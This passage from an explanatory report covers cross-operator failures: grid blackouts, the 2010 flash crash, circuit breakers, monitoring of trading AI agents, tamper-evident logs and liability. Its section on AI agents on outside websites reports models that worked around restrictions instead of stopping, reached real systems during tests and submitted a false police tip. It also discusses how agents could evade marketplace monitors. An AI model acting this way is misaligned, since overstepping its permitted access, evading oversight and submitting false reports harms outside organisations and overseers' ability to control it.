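People therefore had about an hour to prevent the cascade but no chance of stopping it once it started. The Task Force believes that automatic load shedding in northeast Ohio, which would have cut off some customers when the voltage fell too low, might have reduced or prevented the later overloads. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces separated from the failing grid and kept their power, partly because load shedding there helped match demand to supply. Automatic disconnection thus spread the blackout in some places and contained it in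 others. The relays that spread it each responded to conditions on one line, while load shedding responded to the balance between supply and demand across a whole area.

### Giving a coordinator data and authority

NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, could not enforce them in 2003. Its members voted on the rules, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. In 2005, Congress amended the Federal Power Act to allow this, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and NERC's standards became mandatory in 2007.

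Later standards addressed the coordinators' lack of data and authority. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011), the US energy regulator FERC approved standards meant to ensure that coordinators have the data they need and act promptly when the grid exceeds its limits. NERC also requires coordinators to have data links with the operators they oversee. Under NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017), operators must follow a coordinator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Coordinators must also act, and NERC classes a failure to do so as a severe violation.

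The exceptions are narrow enough to be useful. A power company can refuse an order that would wreck its turbine, but not one that would only cost it money. Other shared systems could copy this wording almost unchanged, but their rules would also need to specify how recent the shared data must be. Before the blackout, some companies reported line outages to the grid's shared database immediately, while others updated it once a day, so anyone relying on it could have made plans that assumed a line was working hours after it had gone out of service.

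Good rules settle in advance who must watch the whole system and whom the operators must obey. A system can still collapse under such rules, as happened when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 despite binding European grid rules.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets depend more on automatic stops than on a coordinator's orders. The best-known test of an automatic stop came on 6 May 2010, in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades on the CME exchange in Chicago, while the companies' shares trade on many other exchanges.

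Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They described this sequence:

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
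| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Some traders buy them and sell shares at the same time, which carries the pressure into the stock market |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level early that day. The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes, and prices stabilise and begin to recover |
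| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price, and most shares have recovered |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But volume can rise without any new buyers. Suppose it rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute because traders are quickly reselling the same contracts to one another. The program would then increase its own sales from 1,800 to 5,400 contracts a minute.

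*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini transactions from that day and the three before it. It found that the most active high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, responded to price changes the same way during the crash as before it. A regulator watching those firms for unusual behaviour would probably have found none. The trouble was easier to see in the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries. These never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so the intermediaries could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

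The exchange pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far at once. For the E-mini, the threshold was six index points, or about half a percent. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the reopening price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said its pause, price limits and credit checks had all worked as designed. The record of the E-mini supports this, but the pause did not cover shares or funds, and some of them kept falling to absurd prices after the E-mini had begun to recover.

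### Competing explanations for the crash

In the official account, a large sale met too few buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in another paper called *The Flash Crash* that the links between markets also failed. Traders normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. If that activity broke down, the fund company had to rely on the few buyers in the E-mini market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of them, recommends watching this trading between markets more closely as an early warning.

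Stale data may also have contributed to the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found that the public price feed for a large S&P 500 fund began to lag around the time the crash started. Traders who distrusted their data would have had good reason to stop buying, though the timing alone does not prove that they did.

Prosecutors and regulators drew attention to Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The CFTC announced penalties of more than $38 million in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) and said he had admitted contributing to an extreme order imbalance that day. According to court figures reported by Hedgeweek, his program's orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million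 and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell.

But the program's orders were gone by 2:40 pm Eastern time, more than five minutes before the exchange paused trading. Sarao also manipulated prices on days when the market did not crash. His orders may well have made the market more fragile, but they don't explain the crash well on their own. Aldrich and his co-authors also thought the charges against him were probably overblown.

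These explanations are compatible, and a monitor can act without choosing between them. It can measure a lack of buyers within seconds, whether a fund, a spoofer or a slow data feed caused it.

### Price bands, market-wide halts and broker checks

Regulators started with a simple rule for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The rule's main weakness was that it took effect only after trades had happened at bad prices.

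In 2013, US markets began replacing single-stock circuit breakers with price bands, which block trades at extreme prices rather than pausing trading only after they occur. For most large companies, no trade may take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the end of the day. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

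Regulators also tightened the halts that cover the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. These two halts do not apply after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. At the time of the flash crash on May 6, 2010, the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and it was not triggered. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% at its worst that day, so the current rule would have halted trading.

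Brokers provide an earlier check. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires a broker to test each order before it reaches an exchange. The broker must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or have an obviously wrong price or size. It must also control these tests itself, so it can no longer let customers trade unchecked through its connection to the exchange. The rule did not protect Knight Capital, a broker with inadequate checks, from its own faulty software in 2012. Even well-run checks would miss the shopping agents that all change supplier at once, because each order is reasonable on its own.

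### Whether halts calm a market or speed up selling

A halt gives buyers time to notice low prices and lets traders check whether their data is wrong. The E-mini recovered straight after its five-second pause, which fits this argument, but this is a single case, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

The main objection is that people may rush to sell before a halt prevents them from selling. Suppose an investor must sell today and trading stops when the market is down 7%. If the market has already fallen 6%, the investor has a strong reason to sell immediately, and that sale helps push the fall to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theoretical model of it in 1994.

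China's stock market in January 2016 seems to be a real example. New rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after four days. A falling currency and other worries also drove sales that week, so the halts were not the only cause. But with only two percentage points between the pause and closure, anyone who still wanted to sell had to hurry when trading resumed.

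Halts can also cause trouble by stopping one part of a connected market. On 24 August 2015, US prices fell sharply at the opening, and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. That morning many shares had not opened and others had halted, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against a loss, and many withdrew. One fund that holds equal amounts of each S&P 500 company briefly fell about 40%, while the index was down only about 5%. The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the index had not fallen 7%.

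The evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. The 7% rule stopped US trading on four days as the pandemic spread, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that operate the halts, so they were judging their own system. Still, the US market did not fall rapidly to the point of closure as China's had, and the US limits left six percentage points between the first halt and the second.

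Halts therefore seem most useful when they are short, are far enough apart to let people trade in between, and cover everything that traders must price together. The repeated halts of 2015 also suggest that if the same item stops trading again soon after reopening, the pause has not solved the problem and the operators should look for a broken connection to another market.

### Why human review is too slow

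AI agents can act much faster than people can review what they do. Suppose four operators' systems each take 50 actions a second, and someone needs two minutes to work out whether an alarm is genuine. In that time they complete

4 × 50 × 120 = 24,000 actions.

Checking the 24,000 actions one by one, at ten seconds each, would take about 67 hours. A larger team could check them faster but could not prevent them from taking effect before they were checked.

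Operators can use the same calculation to decide how quickly a stop must work. If they can tolerate at most 1,000 bad actions, and these happen at 200 per second, they have five seconds to detect the problem and stop it. That is too little time to wait for a person's decision, so people have to decide beforehand which measurements will trigger a stop. After a stop, they have to judge when it is safe to restart.

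*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar condition for giving AI systems more freedom. Each safety requirement should have a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named owner who handles the problem next. The paper is conceptual, but power grids already work much like this. Low voltage can trigger load shedding, and a coordinator then decides what to do.

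### Delays, rate limits, partial stops and full stops

The table compares the possible responses for the same four operators during a two-minute review.

| Response | Actions that take effect | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24,000 | Harmless, reversible actions | Damage continues during the review |
| A standing two-minute delay | None of the suspect actions, if someone detects the problem at once and cancels them in time | Purchases and payments that are not urgent | Agents react to conditions that are out of date |
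| A limit of two actions a second each | 960 | Overload | Urgent actions wait behind trivial ones |
| Stopping one operator | 18,000 | A fault with a known source | The other three may be at fault, or may be unable to take on the work |
| Stopping all four after one second | 200 | An unknown cause, and machines that can safely wait | Necessary actions stop too |

Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays to slow down feedback loops between agents. But a delay can make a loop worse. Suppose a seller has 100 units left and agents order 200 units a minute. If the seller's page doesn't update until an order goes through, and that takes two minutes, agents will have ordered 400 units before the displayed stock changes. Delays are therefore safer if agents can see pending orders.

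Stopping can be the most dangerous choice. An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, and a hovering drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. For aircraft, a full stop has to mean halting take-offs and landing the aircraft already in the air in an orderly way. When the United States closed its airspace on 11 September 2001, controllers needed about two and a half hours to clear it of some 4,500 aircraft. If every drone over a city tried to land at once, they could collide above the few available sites. Operators should keep collision avoidance and position reports running during any stop.

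A ban on manoeuvres would leave some satellites on a collision course. Disconnecting a power station from the grid during a shortage makes the shortage worse, while disconnecting some customers relieves it. The operators should therefore agree, for every type of machine, on a safe state that it can reach without further instructions and how long it can stay there.

Restarting also needs a plan. If the four operators keep sending actions during a two-minute full stop, about 24,000 will be waiting at the end. A system with 10% spare capacity can clear only 20 of them a second on top of its normal traffic, so the backlog will last 20 minutes. Releasing everything at once could cause a second overload. A better plan is to delete expired actions, release urgent ones first and let the rest through gradually.

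### Monitoring AI agents that trade or buy for many firms

Reid and colleagues propose that a marketplace shared by AI agents collect monitoring data from every participant and look for agents that simultaneously switch suppliers, change prices or bid. The marketplace could then slow the agents down, limit them or pause all activity, depending on how serious the pattern is. The argument for this is mainly an analogy with stock markets, so operators should begin with mild measures and test the strong ones in a joint exercise.

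The marketplace with 1,000 agents shows why the response should have several levels. Suppose its monitor raises an alarm whenever the number of orders in a minute is more than three standard deviations above the average. Even if the agents are independent, chance alone will cause about two false alarms a day. Twice a day is tolerable for a brief slowdown but not for a full stop. The marketplace could use these levels:

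1. **Orders are unusually high.** The monitor alerts the operators and slows orders that are not urgent.
2. **Orders are high and a product's price has moved 10% in five minutes.** The marketplace pauses new orders for that product, but lets agents cancel orders and complete deliveries.
3. **Several linked products reach the second level.** It stops all new commitments for those products, and a named person decides when to restart.

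The second level requires a large price movement because acting together is not always harmful. If a storm is coming, a thousand agents may all have good reason to order generators.

Price limits will not catch agents that slowly learn to keep prices high. Reid and colleagues cite research which found that German petrol stations' margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. The programs were not based on language models and had no explicit way to communicate. The monitor would have to look for price rises that competitors repeatedly match. Sellers profit from this pattern and have little reason to report it, so the marketplace has to make data sharing a condition of taking part. Where agents trade directly across the open internet, without a marketplace, only a government could require data sharing.

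### Objections over privacy, competition and evasion

Pooled records could expose what a firm's customers buy and what the firm plans to do next. But to detect agents acting together, the monitor needs only the time, product, quantity and a code for the responsible firm. After the 2010 crash, US regulators ordered a combined record of stock trades, but in 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to include individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth.

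A monitor that gave each seller its rivals' current prices and orders would make collusion easier, so firms should send their data to the monitor and receive only alerts and instructions in return. A marketplace that sells its own goods should not run the monitor alone, since it could use the data to study its rivals or pause them when doing so would help its own sales. Written reasons for every stop, open to an outside regulator, would make such self-serving pauses harder to hide.

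Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. A firm can split its orders among many agents, keep each one just below a limit, or move to a marketplace that has no limits. Counting all of an owner's agents together addresses splitting if the marketplace verifies identities. Preventing firms from evading limits by moving requires agreements between marketplaces, much as US market-wide halts stop trading on every stock exchange.

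Reid and colleagues want the marketplace to keep its circuit-breaker triggers secret to prevent agents from staying just below them. Secrecy could also weaken the magnet effect, since agents would not know exactly when to rush. But honest firms could not prepare for a secret limit or check that it applied equally to everyone, and agents might work it out after a few stops. A reasonable compromise is to publish the responses and a range for each trigger, vary the exact value within that range, and let an independent auditor see the values.

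The monitor also needs testing, so that its operators don't assume all is well when the alarm has failed, as FirstEnergy's operators did. They can send a harmless test signal through it every few minutes and measure how long the signal takes to reach the person on duty. If a signal doesn't arrive, they should treat the system as unmonitored and reduce traffic to a level that people can manage by hand until test signals get through again.

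## Reconstructing a failure across operators

Once operators have contained a failure, they need to find out how it happened. Each holds only part of the evidence and may fear that sharing it will help a rival or a court. They therefore have to agree in advance to keep an audit trail, a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what and when.

### What each operator should record

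All operators should synchronise their clocks to the same time source, and each should log how far its clock drifts from it. A one-second error hardly matters in a dispute over a satellite manoeuvre planned hours ahead, but it can make the order of events impossible to establish when an electricity grid collapses within seconds.

Each encounter, order or alarm needs an identifier that every operator uses. Without one, an investigator has to match records by time and place, which is unreliable when clocks differ or several similar events happen together. The sender of a message should log when it left, and the receiver when it arrived. If a message then appears in only one log, the investigator knows to look for a broken connection, a software fault or a deleted record.

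The operators should also log which software version each machine was running and each AI agent's limits at the time, since the company may have changed either before anyone investigates. Even a complete log may be hard to interpret. Reid and colleagues list messages between agents that drift "beyond human legibility" as a possible failure. This is another reason to require a fixed form for any message that commits a company.

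### What a signed log proves

An operator can sign its log just as it signs its messages, which rules out changes by outsiders. But the operator could still change an entry and sign the log again.

Chaining the entries makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a record into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different fingerprint. The operator calculates each new fingerprint from the latest entry and the previous fingerprint:

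hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone changes entry 500, the fingerprints of that entry and all later ones change too. An operator that sends its latest fingerprint to its rivals every minute can't rewrite anything older than a minute without them noticing. The rivals learn almost nothing about the operator's business if each entry includes some random data, which prevents them from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the fingerprint.

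The signature and the chain prove that the operator committed to a particular record by a particular time, but not that the record is true. A faulty altimeter produces a signed but wrong altitude, and an operator can leave out an embarrassing event without having to alter the log later. The best check is another company's record of the same event. Receivers should therefore return a signed receipt for every important message, so that the sender holds evidence the receiver can't delete.

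### Three logs of one collision

Suppose companies A, B and C fly delivery drones over a city. A's drone develops a fault and has to descend through an area where B's and C's drones are flying. Under the companies' agreement, the first company to announce a move makes it, and any company that has received the announcement must hold its drone's course. B's and C's drones both turn and collide with each other.

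C's log records its drone turning at 12:00:00, and B's log records B's announcement at 12:00:11. C therefore argues that its drone turned 11 seconds before B announced anything. C's log also has no entry for the announcement.

The investigator first compares the clocks, using a warning that A had sent to both companies. A sent it at t₁ and received B's reply at t₄, both on A's clock. B received the warning at t₂ and replied at t₃, both on B's clock. If the two messages took equally long to arrive, B's clock is ahead of A's by

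[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2.

A sent the warning at 12:00:00.0 and received the reply at 12:00:00.6. B logged the warning at 12:00:08.2 and its own reply at 12:00:08.4. B's clock is therefore ((8.2 − 0.0) + (8.4 − 0.6)) / 2 = 8 seconds fast. The two messages spent a total of 0.4 seconds in transit, so this estimate is wrong by at most 0.2 seconds, however that time was split between them. By the same calculation, C's clock is 5 seconds slow, with the same possible error.

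| Event | Time in the log | Time on A's clock |
|---|---|---|
| B announces its move | 12:00:11.0 (B) | 12:00:03.0 |
| B gets C's signed receipt for the announcement | 12:00:11.4 (B) | 12:00:03.4 |
| B's drone turns | 12:00:12.0 (B) | 12:00:04.0 |
| C's drone turns | 12:00:00.0 (C) | 12:00:05.0 |
| The drones collide | 12:00:17.0 (B), 12:00:04.0 (C) | 12:00:09.0 |

B and C logged the collision 13 seconds apart, which matches the gap expected if one clock is 8 seconds fast and the other 5 seconds slow.

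B had C's receipt 1.6 seconds before C's drone turned. Clock errors could account for at most 0.4 seconds of that gap, so C had received the announcement before the turn. The investigator finds the reason for the turn in the software records. The night before, C had installed an update that sent receipts before passing messages to the flight software. The flight software stalled and never processed the announcement, so C's log accurately recorded what that software had handled. C still broke its duty to hold course, because its system had received the message.

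The evidence would be much weaker if C's drone had turned at 12:00:03.2. The announcement arrived between 12:00:03.0 and 12:00:03.4, so nobody could tell whether it came before or after the turn. Both companies might then have followed the agreement, in which case the fault would lie in the rule, which let B's drone turn before C had confirmed that its own drone was holding course.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

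Investigators faced these problems on a much larger scale after continental Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an Expert Panel, as EU law requires after a blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, whose 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. The panel also included representatives of Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC.

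ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives this sequence:

| Spanish time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The grid's frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
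| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The blackout was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, which can make another disconnect. Automatic load shedding, which might have helped in Ohio in 2003, could not stop this cascade. It disconnects customers to correct a shortage of power, but this also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further.

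The panel found several weaknesses that combined to cause the collapse. Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 and then halves its output, it absorbs only 10, even if the grid needs it to absorb more. Conventional power stations had to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but some fell short. They had no required response time and faced no financial penalty for missing the target.

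Grid staff also had to manually connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 they were using about 58% of the reactors' capacity and had no time to connect the rest. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves. Many generators' protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Shortly before the collapse, the grid operators had damped two oscillations, but the measures they used also raised the voltage.

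### Missing records

The panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected before the blackout. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners of these plants all said they had no fault records. The panel also could not determine the exact order of events, because many were very close together and some clocks were poorly synchronised. Its list of disconnections may be incomplete.

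Some companies were also reluctant to hand over the records they did have. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E wrote to the Spanish government asking for help. Its letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), relayed Red Eléctrica's report that generators and local distribution companies were citing legal duties of confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data confidential and use it only for the investigation. By contrast, the grid operators in Portugal and France collected the data and sent it on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

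The other side complained too. *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds* (Rinaldi, 2025) reports that the industry group Eurelectric accused Red Eléctrica and ENTSO-E of not sharing data, and objected that the panel had no members from the distributors' associations. The objection has some force, because a company is more likely to release unflattering records to a panel that does not include its adversary. The panel's leaders came from unaffected countries, but the association that set it up represents grid operators, and Red Eléctrica had a seat while the generators and distributors had none.

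### The competing accounts

Red Eléctrica has consistently blamed the generators. Red Eléctrica (2025) said its planning always assumed generators would meet their obligations. When the panel's final report came out, Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that it "did not fail". It counted at least nine incorrect disconnections, whereas operators plan for the loss of any one element. It also cited simulations that panel participants from outside the company had run, in which the blackout did not happen if conventional power stations absorbed more reactive power.

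The generators pointed to how others ran and regulated the grid. In a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations named a lack of voltage control as a key theme and said the law had not allowed renewable plants to help control it. At a hearing of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, a member said Iberdrola and other companies had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the failure and on the morning it happened.

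A Spanish government committee found fault with both Red Eléctrica and the power stations. The committee concluded, in a report that the energy minister sent to the panel (Aagesen Muñoz, 2025), that the grid had too little voltage control that day. Red Eléctrica had not replaced a power station that became unavailable the evening before, and several power stations responsible for controlling voltage had not done so adequately. The government also rejected claims that its reliance on renewable energy had exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

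In *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, Sanchez Molina considered the panel's account broadly consistent with the government's, while Red Eléctrica considered it consistent with its own. Both readings have some support because the panel described many interacting causes. But Red Eléctrica goes too far in treating the report as proof that it did nothing wrong. The panel expressly declined to assign responsibility, so its report doesn't clear any company. Its list of causes also includes the manual reactors, which are part of the grid rather than of any power station.

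### When no single error is decisive

Such disputes are hard to settle because each company can correctly say that another's failure was decisive. Suppose the voltage can rise by 10 kilovolts before a cascade begins, and four companies' failures add 3 kilovolts each. The total rise is 12 kilovolts, so the cascade begins. If any one company had done its job, the rise would have been 9 kilovolts and the cascade would not have begun.

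If a fifth company makes the same mistake, the total rises to 15, and correcting any one failure would only reduce it to 12. Each company can then say, also correctly, that the cascade would have happened without its mistake. The first four companies behaved the same way in both cases, but the fifth company's mistake gives them a new defence.

Red Eléctrica's simulation argument is of the first kind. If the simulations are right, better performance by the power stations would have prevented the blackout. Faster reactors or lower voltage limits might also have prevented it. An investigator should test each correction separately and in combination, then report all that would have worked. The operators can then choose the cheapest and most reliable, even if they never agree on whose failure mattered most.

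### Investigating for safety and for enforcement

Aviation keeps accident investigation separate from punishment. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that underlies international aviation rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Authorities may use witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes only after weighing the benefit against the likely harm to future investigations.

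The protection encourages people to admit mistakes that no machine recorded. In the United States, pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, though this does not cover accidents or crimes. The drawback is that a safety investigation does not judge who wronged the victims, so after the Überlingen collision their families had to wait for the courts to decide.

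Enforcement can provide that judgement and compel a reluctant company to produce evidence, but it makes people more careful about what they volunteer. In April 2026, Spain's CNMC opened one case against Red Eléctrica and 19 cases concerning power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). CNMC (2026) said it had found signs of long-lasting breaches, some on days other than that of the blackout, and that the cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to any company. A regulator can thus punish a breach without proving that it caused the blackout, which avoids the arithmetic problem. If generators did break the rules for long periods, Red Eléctrica's assumption that they would comply is also harder to defend.

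Red Eléctrica (2026) asked the CNMC to drop its case, arguing that the charges were too vague to answer and that the regulator had a conflict of interest. The CNMC does have an interest in defending the grid's operating rules, because it approves many of them. CNMC (2026) maintained that the system had adequate rules and mechanisms to guarantee supply at the time, while the European panel wanted regulation to adapt.

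The proceedings are also slow. In October the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By early December 2026, more than 19 months after the blackout, it was still preparing its first proposed fines, which were for minor breaches and had a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The three cases the regulator had classed as very serious include those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

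Shared systems need both kinds of investigation, but the two teams should have different access to evidence. Both should have access to machine logs, since a company has to keep them anyway and shouldn't escape a penalty by giving them to the safety team first. Interviews and voluntary reports should stay with the safety team unless someone acted deliberately or tampered with evidence. The two teams should have separate staff. The CNMC had three members on the European panel while it was gathering evidence for its own proceedings, so a generator could reasonably have wondered whether ENTSO-E's promise of confidentiality would hold.

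### AI agents on other organisations' websites

An investigation can't begin until someone notices the failure, and the organisation affected may not know that another company's machine was involved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

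By September Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the open internet in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. The same partner had built the tests in all four cases, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

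Anthropic reported a broader set of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

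In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, but the police had good reason to object. A more plausible tip could have wasted days of detectives' time, and for two months only Anthropic had the records that would have shown where this one came from. If agents carried a verifiable identity, the police could have traced the tip themselves.

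### Faster notice and better records

Operators can reduce such delays by agreeing on deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity is a useful model. It requires an organisation to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Operators would need to add a duty to warn any outsider their machines have affected. They would also need a deadline for detection, because a company could otherwise delay its reporting deadlines by not looking for incidents. A weekly search of each agent's actions on outside systems would have given Anthropic a chance to find the Philadelphia tip within days.

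The searches take staff time. If an automatic check wrongly flags one transcript in 100,000, a search of 481 million produces about 4,800 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take staff 800 hours. Operators can reduce the work by checking first for actions that changed something outside the company, such as a submitted form or a purchase.

Tamper-evident logs need little storage. A 32-byte fingerprint every minute adds up to about 17 megabytes a year for each operator. If four operators each log 50 actions a second at 2 kilobytes per action, their full records take up about 12.6 terabytes a year in total, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Protecting trade secrets and personal data is harder than storing the logs. To do so, the operators can keep the full records themselves, encrypted, and let a neutral investigator read the relevant hours after an incident.

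They also have to keep the records long enough. American drone service providers must retain their data for at least 45 days, so if a failure took two months to come to light, as the one in Philadelphia did, some could already have deleted the data. A year would be a safer minimum for records of serious commitments and alarms.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes registering every AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Software would check each agent's actions against its legal authority and record each decision. The paper argues that courts will otherwise struggle to trace who is liable for an agent's actions. With a register, the Philadelphia police would have known whom to contact, but only if the website had requested the agent's registration. The paper acknowledges that agents outside the scheme remain a problem and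 that the design still needs testing in practice.

A shared incident database would let operators learn from one another's failures, but companies fear that their reports will end up in court. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached real systems during safety testing. Blycha and colleagues recount that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including a July incident at the AI company Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. Other companies may decide to disclose less, although silence would do little to help a company accused of misleading the public.

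A database modeled on NASA's pilot reporting system could remove names and protect voluntary accounts while leaving the underlying logs open to regulators. The penalty for failing to keep those logs should be at least as large as the penalty for the worst failure they could reveal. Otherwise, a company that expects trouble is better off with no records, and an investigator can't tell whether they are missing by accident or on purpose.

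## Dividing the losses between operators

An investigation can establish what each operator did without settling who pays. Often one company causes an error, another has a duty to prevent it, and a third pays for it. In the UK flight-plan failure of 2023, the fault was in software from Frequentis Comsoft, and NATS had the duty to keep processing flight plans. The airlines had not caused the failure, but consumer law made them pay for stranded passengers' refunds, meals and hotels.

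Operators sometimes have good reason to separate the duty to prevent an accident, the duty to pay victims first, and the final share of the cost. The company that can prevent an accident most cheaply may be too small to compensate the victims, so an agreement can make it responsible for prevention and have a richer or insured company pay first. But if the company responsible for prevention never bears any of the cost, it has little financial reason to be careful.

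### Six rules for dividing a loss

| Rule | Who pays | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | An operator that took less care than it should have | The required level of care, the failure to take it, and that the failure caused the loss |
| Strict liability | The operator whose machine caused the loss, however careful it was | Which machine caused the loss |
| Joint and several liability | Any liable operator may have to pay the victim in full, and can then claim from the others | That each operator is liable |
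| Proportional shares | Each liable operator, up to its own percentage | The percentages |
| Mutual waiver | Each operator bears its own losses | That the waiver covers the loss |
| Insurance pool | A fund that all the operators pay into | That the pool covers the loss |

Operators can combine these rules. They could be strictly liable, jointly and severally, to people outside the system, and then divide the cost among themselves according to fault.

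Joint and several liability matters most when an operator goes bankrupt. The other operators then have to cover what it owed the victim, even if one of them was only 10% responsible. Under proportional shares, the victim would lose that money.

The choice between strict and fault liability also affects how much operators do. Under a fault rule, a drone company that takes the required care pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, so it has no financial reason to consider whether another thousand flights a day are worth the risk. Under strict liability, the company pays for accidents on the extra flights too. Steven Shavell analysed this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

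### How sharing weakens care

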